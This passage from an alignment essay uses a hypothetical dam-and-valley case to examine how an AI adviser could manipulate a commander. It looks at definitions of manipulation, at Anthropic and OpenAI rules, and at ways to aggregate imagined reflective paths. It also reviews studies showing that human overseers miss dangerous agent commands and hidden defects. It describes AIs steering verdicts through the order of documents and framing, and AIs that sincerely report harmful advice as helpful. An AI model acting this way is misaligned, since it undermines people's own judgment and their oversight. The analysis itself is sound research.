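This seems like the best candidate rule for the dam. The AI would keep explaining porous rock until the commander could say what happens when water gets into it, and then stop. A quiz could check her understanding without asking for her verdict. Moral arguments are harder to quiz her on. Suppose the residents argue in their letters that no amount of water justifies destroying a community, and the commander shrugs. She may have rejected the argument or failed to grasp it, and an AI that suspects she failed to grasp it will explain it again. Someone also has to choose the facts for the quiz.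 And a commander who can recite everything in both dossiers may still decide based on which one she read first.

Another commenter would test for manipulation by checking whether the outcome depends on the person. An AI that wants a world full of pink ponies will argue differently with a horse lover and a horse hater, but both will end up wanting ponies. If the AI is counseling them instead, nobody can predict where they will end up without knowing what they are like. This test would catch an AI that gets every commander to approve the flood, but it would miss one that steers commanders to make its forecasts accurate. That AI moves each commander to whichever verdict is easiest to predict for her, so the outcome depends heavily on who she is.

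### Reading overridden preferences from behavior

None of these rules uses the commander's behavior as evidence of manipulation. If somebody has overridden her preferences, she will probably act against them, and an AI that knew her preferences could notice.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) turns this into a definition. It describes a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into her behavior, p(R), and contains all her biases and mistakes. Her regret is how much worse her actual behavior scores on R than the best possible behavior would. An AI overrides her preferences when it puts her in a situation where her own behavior leads to high regret.

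To use the definition, the AI has to know R. Suppose the commander wants either to save the homes or to secure the water, and that getting the outcome she wants is worth 1 and the other outcome 0. Her regret is then the probability that she decides against her own wishes:

| What she really wants | Regret with the engineers' dossier first | Regret with the residents' dossier first |
|---|---|---|
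| To save the homes | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| To secure the water | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If the commander wants to save the homes, the AI overrides her when it puts the engineers' dossier on top, and if she wants the water, it overrides her when it puts the residents' dossier on top. Both rows fit her behavior perfectly, since she approves with the same probabilities in each.

More observation won't help. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behavior if the planner can be anything, since a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behavior regardless. They also show that having the AI prefer the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. If an explanation fits, reversing both what the person wants and what she tries to achieve gives another that fits and is about as simple. For example, a commander who wants to save the valley and is fairly good at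 it behaves exactly like one who wants to destroy it and is reliably bad at it.

When a commander changes her mind after an AI has influenced her, at least three explanations fit. She may be as rational as before but want something different. The AI may have disabled her judgment but, by luck, left her doing exactly what she now wants. Or she may want what she always wanted but be acting against it. The AI has overridden her only in the third case, and nothing in her conduct rules out the other two.

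People judge each other's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that an AI would need such assumptions too. The AI might also examine a person's internal reasoning. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have decided from his confident manner that she will lose. An observer could distinguish these by the details of her thinking, but only if they already knew what each part of it represented.

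More alarmingly, as they acknowledge, their definition has no neutral point. If the AI could make the commander perfectly rational and doesn't, her avoidable mistakes count as regret that the AI caused. An AI that followed this definition would have grounds to rebuild her judgment or take the decision away from her, even though the rule was meant to stop AIs from overriding people.

### Byrnes against a precise definition, and two replies

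Each definition so far has failed in a different way. Byrnes suspects they all fail because the everyday concept of manipulation rests on a false picture of people.

In that picture, a person's free will is a cause that has no cause of its own. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated him. If nobody interfered, we trace it to Ahmed's will and look no further. But Ahmed's will has causes too, including his upbringing, his biology and what he had for breakfast. The better an observer can model him, the less sense it makes to ask whether an act was his own. Byrnes expects a very capable AI to see people this way, as systems that respond predictably to what happens to them.

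He also thinks people choose between the words mostly by whether they approve, calling influence they like "counsel" and influence they dislike "manipulation." People who are good at influencing others rarely call what they do manipulation, and he cites the title of *How to Win Friends and Influence People* as an example. An AI with a goal of its own and a rule against manipulation might therefore slowly shift people's minds and norms toward its goal while sincerely regarding each step as helpful advice.

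One commenter answers that deception, at least, can be defined without reference to free will: one party causes another to hold false beliefs, and the other acts on them in a way that serves the first. This definition fits the case of Bob and the button, but it helps less with the commander's case, because both dossiers are true.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave the most ambitious reply. He argues that a general intelligence probably solves problems by breaking them into smaller ones and assigning each to a different part of itself. A part could often do its own job more easily by taking over the others. A mind whose parts kept doing this would never finish anything complicated, so any working mind must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other. If capable minds tend to find the same way, then non-manipulation is a real concept that can be discovered, even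 if nobody can define it yet.

Byrnes responded with the example of a wet wool sweater that he wants to wear in ten minutes. A hot dryer would dry it fastest but would shrink it. The part of his mind that is drying the sweater doesn't delete his wish to look nice, and he thinks this is because the wish never leaves the back of his mind. Wentworth said that the real danger was a part grabbing more attention, and that this does happen, as when people get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Another commenter posed a better puzzle, which is why a hungry person may tie a string around her finger to remember to buy food but doesn't make herself vomit so that she will be hungrier and buy more.

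Wentworth calls his argument frustratingly non-constructive. It is a decent reason to keep looking for a definition, but the one he hopes to find might not protect the commander. The parts of one mind serve a larger purpose that can be used to settle conflicts between them, and each has a definite task that the others could disrupt. The commander and an AI that wants the flood share no such purpose. Her task is also to decide what she wants, so there may be nothing definite for the AI to avoid disrupting.

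Harms's distinction between values and plans is more modest, and it already handles the porous rock example. Byrnes's remaining objection is practical. He works on AIs with motivations loosely modeled on the human brain's, and his only promising ideas are for giving them simple, concrete goals. "Don't change her values, but do change her plans" isn't such a goal. He declines to say whether it would work for language models, which can at least follow an instruction that nobody has defined exactly.

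His argument is therefore stronger against a formula meant to withstand a powerful AI's search for loopholes than against a rule with some unclear cases. Courts punish fraud without a formula for it, and people can recognize a hypnotic spiral as manipulation without a theory of the will.

### The rules that developers use now

Developers have settled for rules of that kind. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells its Claude models not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and not to create false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements. It adds that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 editions, forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering includes hiding relevant facts and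 selectively emphasizing or omitting viewpoints.

Neither company wrote its rules for the valley, but they give fairly clear answers to some of its problems:

| What the AI does | Anthropic's rules | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Warns her truthfully that the dam would fail | Allowed | Allowed |
| Puts the engineers' dossier on top to get the flood approved | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Puts the residents' dossier on top because her verdict is then easier to predict | Forbidden, if the AI knows its reason | Unclear |
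| Announces 80% without saying that 20% would also have come true | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Follows a filing habit that training favored for its effect on verdicts | Missed | Missed |
| Acts on a silent forecast after choosing the imagined reading order | Missed | Missed |

The disclosure test works well against deliberate steering. An aide would not want to say aloud, "I put this folder on top because it makes you eight times as likely to approve," and would hardly be more comfortable saying, "I put it there because your answer is then easier to guess." OpenAI's rule is less clear about the second case, because an AI whose only goal is to predict the commander correctly has no agenda for the valley, although accuracy could itself be called an agenda.

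Both rules depend on the AI knowing why it does what it does. An AI whose filing habit survived only because its developers kept the best forecaster can honestly say that this is just how it files things. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users nearly always described their harmful advice as good for the user, so they might have passed a disclosure test too. One of Byrnes's commenters worries about an AI that searches for influence its user wouldn't consider manipulative. It could find influence that she would calmly accept but might be horrified by if she saw it from outside.

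Developers could partly fill this gap by swapping the dossiers' effects in a simulation, because that test doesn't rely on the AI's account of itself. If selection built up the habit over a year, they would have to rerun the selection with the effects swapped, since the finished AI would keep filing dossiers as before.

Neither rule covers the silent forecast, for a simpler reason. The AI has not told or shown the commander anything, so rules about how it may influence her, including a ban on manipulation, don't apply. Other rules might stop it, such as OpenAI's requirement that autonomous models keep side effects under control.

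## What should the AI do when different paths give different verdicts?

Suppose the AI privately imagines the commander reading the two dossiers in each order and finds that the order would probably decide her verdict. A ban on manipulation doesn't tell the AI what to do with this finding. It could respond in at least five ways:

| Response | What happens to the valley | Who ends up deciding |
|---|---|---|
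| Act on the average | No flood, because 45% is below one half | Whoever weighted the paths and set the threshold |
| Act only if the sampled paths agree | No flood, because they disagree | Whoever chose which paths to sample and what happens by default |
| Report the disagreement and ask | Nothing until she answers | The commander, under the influence of the report |
| Warn without acting | The AI floods it only if she insists after the warning | The commander, though the AI chooses when to warn |
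| Take the most reversible step | Trucks bring water to the town for now | Whoever judges what is reversible, and later the commander |

### What an average hides

An average always gives an answer, but it doesn't show what kind of disagreement produced it. Suppose another commander has a 0.45 chance of approving whichever dossier she reads first. She is undecided, and nobody can steer her by changing the order of the dossiers. The commander in the valley story usually ends up on one side or the other, and the reading order largely determines which. Both have an average of 0.45, so an AI that used only the average would treat them alike.

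Averaging works even worse for questions of degree. If she would want a 40-meter dam after reading the dossiers in one order and no dam after reading them in the other, the average is a 20-meter dam. A dam that size might flood half the houses and still leave the town short of water, and she might reject it no matter which dossier she read first.

### How many agreeing paths are enough?

Under an agreement rule, the AI samples several reflective paths and acts only if the commander approves at the end of every one. This protects the valley well. If each path ends in approval with probability 0.45, all 20 paths in a sample of 20 would end in approval about once in 8.6 million tries. Even if the AI always imagined her starting with the engineers' dossier, the chance of 20 approvals would be about 1%.

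It is harder to say what unanimity proves when the AI does find it. Let d be the share of all possible paths on which she would dissent. The chance that 20 independently sampled paths all end in approval is (1 − d)²⁰. If d were 14%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so 14% is the 95% upper bound on d. For n unanimous paths, the bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Twenty approvals out of 20 are therefore compatible with dissent on one path in seven. To bring the bound below 1%, the AI needs 299 unanimous paths. Surgeons face the same problem when an operation has not yet gone wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut: after n operations without a complication, the upper bound is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. For 300 paths, this gives 1%.

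The true share of dissenting paths may be much lower than the bound. A best estimate also depends on what the developers believed before sampling. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that statisticians should use such prior information openly. Suppose the developers know that every order is either uncontested, with all paths agreeing, or contested, with one path in ten dissenting. If half of their orders are contested, 20 approvals reduce the chance that this order is contested from 50% to 11%. If nine in ten are contested, the same 20 approvals reduce it only from 90% to 52%. The second case may be closer to the truth, because an AI needs an agreement rule mainly for unclear orders, where dissent is likely.

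Winkler and colleagues also warn that upper bounds meant to be cautious can backfire in later decisions. This could easily happen if an AI compared plans by their upper bounds on the rate of dissent. If it sampled 20 paths for digging wells and found no dissent, the bound would be 14%. If it sampled 300 paths for repairing pipes and found dissent on 20, the bound would be under 10%. The AI would choose the pipes, even though no sampled path had produced an objection to the wells.

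The formula assumes that the sampled paths are independent. Suppose the 20 paths fall into four groups, and all the paths in a group begin with the same document, which settles the verdict. The AI then has only four independent results, and the bound rises to 53%. As with single imagined readings, the AI must not keep drawing new batches until it gets a result it likes. If one path in ten dissents, ten batches of 20 have a 73% chance of including at least one unanimous batch.

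More sampling can't correct a bad choice of which paths to sample from. In an extreme version of the valley case, the commander always approves if she reads the engineers' dossier first and always refuses if she reads the residents' first. An AI that imagines only the first order will get 300 approvals out of 300. The 1% bound on refusals is then correct for paths that begin with the engineers' dossier, but if a coin toss decided the order, half of the paths would end in refusal. The residents' homes depend much more on the choice of distribution than on whether the AI samples 20 paths or 300.

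Sampling from a very wide distribution creates the opposite problem, because a single odd path can block a plan. If one path in a hundred is absurd and ends in refusal whatever the plan, a rule that requires all 300 sampled paths to approve will block about 95% of all plans, including harmless ones such as fixing a leaking pipe. The designers could accept 95% agreement instead, or exclude absurd paths, but then they have to decide how much dissent to ignore or which paths are absurd.

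The ParetoUD objective of Carroll and colleagues is similar to this rule but stricter, because it gives a veto to every self the person could come to have. A finite sample of those selves can't show that none would use the veto. If only inaction meets the objective, Carroll and colleagues suggest that people should reconsider whether to build the system. They see a trade-off between helping only where the help is unambiguous, which favors inaction, and making difficult judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable. A town that is running out of water may not want its AI to resolve that trade-off by doing nothing.

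### Spread, and waiting for a decision

The disagreement between the commander's paths is an example of what Yudkowsky called spread in his 2004 essay. Where humanity's future wishes show a lot of spread, he wanted the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, he thought a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. In the valley, this favors calling the commander over acting on the average.

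Yudkowsky also thought an extrapolation should need less certainty to prevent something than to bring it about. He imagined an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. By this standard, the 55% chance that the commander would refuse is a good reason to hold off the flood, though a 55% chance of approval would not have been enough to start it.

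The asymmetry makes sense because people can still build a dam next year, but they can't easily restore a drowned village. But it depends on how somebody describes the choice, since the town could say that the flood prevents a drought. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky demoted his rules about influence to guesses about what a pleasant future might contain. He had come to worry that requiring so much agreement would make it too hard to move away from the programmers' first solution. A default in the valley that only near-unanimity could overturn would have the same problem.

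Taking the most reversible step is a practical way to keep options open. The AI could send water trucks and drill a few test wells while the commander decides. But a delay that is reversible for her may not be for someone else, such as a farmer near the town whose orchard dies in the meantime. Small steps can also become part of the reflective path. If the AI sends surveyors into the valley and offers the residents compensation, which it could withdraw at any time, some families will leave. By the time she decides, the valley may be half empty, and she may find flooding it much easier to approve.

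### Warning her instead of acting

Arbital recommends that an AI warn the user about a predicted change of mind instead of acting on it. The page also suggests that the AI may be safer if it uses its model of the user only to flag problems in plans that come from elsewhere. An error in the model then causes a false alarm or a missed problem, but can't produce a dangerous plan.

Suppose the commander reads only the engineers' dossier and orders the AI to flood the valley. The AI predicts that the residents' letters would change her mind. If it acted on this prediction, it would not flood the valley, and she might never learn why. If it warns her instead, she can read the letters and find out whether the prediction was right.

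The commander may ignore the warning. Yudkowsky's essay includes a genie that tries to explain to Fred why his wish is dangerous, then grants it after Fred orders it to stop talking back. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting Fred. His view fits Arbital's advice, because the genie knows the wish is dangerous, while an AI that predicts a change of mind may be mistaken. If the AI had good evidence that the dam would collapse, warning the commander once and then obeying would make it much like the genie. If it predicts only that she would come to care more about the houses, it has a weaker case for doing anything beyond the warning.

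A warning helps most when the commander is missing something. If she has already read both dossiers, starting with the engineers', the AI can only tell her that she would probably have refused if she had started with the residents'. She can't unread them. At best, she learns that her verdict is fragile, and she may decide to wait or ask someone else.

The AI's wording can also affect what she decides. If it says "You would change your mind if you read the letters," she may change her mind because the AI predicted she would. Saying "There are forty letters you haven't read" gives her the same opportunity to reconsider, with less influence on what she concludes.

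Even truthful warnings can bias the result, depending on when the AI gives them. Suppose a coin flip decides the reading order, and warning her that her verdict is fragile makes her reverse it half the time. If the AI warns her only before irreversible acts, it warns her after she approves but not after she refuses, and the chance of a flood falls from 45% to 22.5%. If it warns her after either verdict, the chance is 50%. Yudkowsky's asymmetry could justify the one-sided rule, but the town should know that someone chose to use it.

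### Asking her which path to take

The AI could instead tell the commander what it found on each path and ask how she wants to reflect. This seems the most respectful option, and it leaves the decision to her, as it should. But she reads the report before she decides, so it is part of her path. The AI has to choose which reading order to mention first, whether to write that she would approve four times out of five or refuse once in five, and whether to call the project a flood or a reservoir. A range that follows a fixed rule, like Heitzig's, would restrict the numbers but not the words around them.

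The effect of the order is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose she has no preference between the two paths and chooses whichever the report lists first 70% of the time. If "engineers first" is at the top, she approves the flood with probability

0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.59,

and if "residents first" is at the top, with probability

0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.31.

The AI can still move the probability by 28 points through the layout of its report, compared with 70 points if it arranges the dossiers itself.

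The developers could add a question that lets her choose which path the report lists first. If she again picks the first option 70% of the time, the AI's influence falls to about 11 points, and a third question would bring it down to between 4 and 5, so the developers wouldn't have to keep adding questions forever. But as the questions accumulate, her probability of approval approaches 0.45, the same as if a coin toss had chosen the path. The extra questions remove the AI's influence without revealing any deeper opinion about the valley. If she always picked the first option, they wouldn't reduce the AI's influence at all.

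Asking her is more valuable if she has a reason to prefer one path. She may believe that people who stand to lose their homes should speak first. Asking lets her act on that belief, while averaging the verdicts or flipping a coin does not. But she might hold the belief because she walked through the valley last week. If she had spent the week at the waterworks, she might think that a decision about water should begin with the engineers. Her choice of path then depends on an earlier path, which the AI may have influenced by arranging her calendar.

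### Will she still be checking?

All of this assumes that the commander reads the report carefully and doesn't become complacent because the AI is nearly always right, a risk Arbital warns about.

Anthropic tested something similar with 1,053 paid testers, who approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figures in support of a product that automates the checking. An automated classifier caught 89% of the same commands. A second AI could perhaps check the commander's reports as well, but people disagree about which account of the valley is fair, whereas they mostly agree on what makes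 a command dangerous.

In ordinary use, users reject 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent proposes but only 3% of its requests to run single commands. They seem to pay more attention to larger questions, though plans may also give them more to disagree with. This suggests asking the commander a few important questions instead of many small ones.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied errors that are hard to notice, as a slanted report would be. They had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent, whose code sometimes contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, but participants still failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

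A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, and some tasks were much harder than others. If the pattern holds, a commander who catches her AI in a mistake will read its next report carefully, but perhaps not the one after that.

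Their success rate also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first solutions turned out. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Developers could give the commander similar feedback by occasionally slanting a report on a minor decision and telling her afterwards. But she would lose some time to fake problems and might begin to distrust honest advice.

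People still oversee AI agents as they gain experience, but they do it differently. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. That is a sensible way to supervise a coding agent, but it would help the commander less, because a report that lists the engineers' path first doesn't look unusual.

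### Safeguards and their costs

Developers could set the layout of the report themselves instead of leaving it to the AI. A fixed form would give each path the same amount of space, show the chances of both approval and refusal, explain how the AI sampled the paths, and list them in random order. Filling it in takes almost no time. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies, and in one of them, an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, with no meaningful change in accuracy. A tidy form might likewise reassure the commander more than it should. It also leaves out any advice that doesn't fit. For example, she won't hear about the porous rock under the dam if the form has no space for it. Adding a space for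 other remarks would let the AI choose how to frame them.

The commander could choose advisers of her own, perhaps a hydrologist and someone who grew up in the valley. She should choose them before the AI reports, so that the report can't influence whom she picks. This might take a week or two. The advisers will probably understand less than the AI does, so they may talk her out of good advice. They may also have consulted an AI, possibly the same one.

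Yudkowsky considered a more limited kind of outsider, a "Last Judge," who would look at the predicted outcome of an extrapolation and answer only yes or no. For the valley, this could be a magistrate from another town with a veto over the flood. Restricting the judge to yes or no doesn't restrict what the AI can show the judge. Yudkowsky also worried that a judge might veto real progress. Many Americans of 1800, including some abolitionists, would have been horrified by parts of American life in 2000 that most people now accept.

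A right to reflect without the AI would let the commander take both dossiers home for two weeks, while the town pays for water trucks. Two weeks may not be enough if the AI has already argued with her. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, most of the AI's effect had faded after about ten months, but that is little evidence of how much fades in the first two weeks. She would also give up the AI's advice just when she needs it, and wouldn't hear about the porous rock until the two weeks were over. The AI could be allowed to interrupt her with important facts, but it would then decide which facts are important.

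Finally, developers could limit how far the AI extrapolates by allowing only what Yudkowsky called short-distance forecasts, whose conclusions the person would readily accept if someone explained them. This causes no delay, and it rules out forecasts about what the commander would think after ten years of living in the valley. But it also rules out advice that takes a long time to appreciate. An AI under this limit might never have told a slave owner in 1800 what years of listening to abolitionists would have taught him. The limit also does little to resolve the valley case, because reading two dossiers is already a short path and still produces opposite verdicts. Whether the commander would readily accept a conclusion also depends on who explains it and what they mention first.
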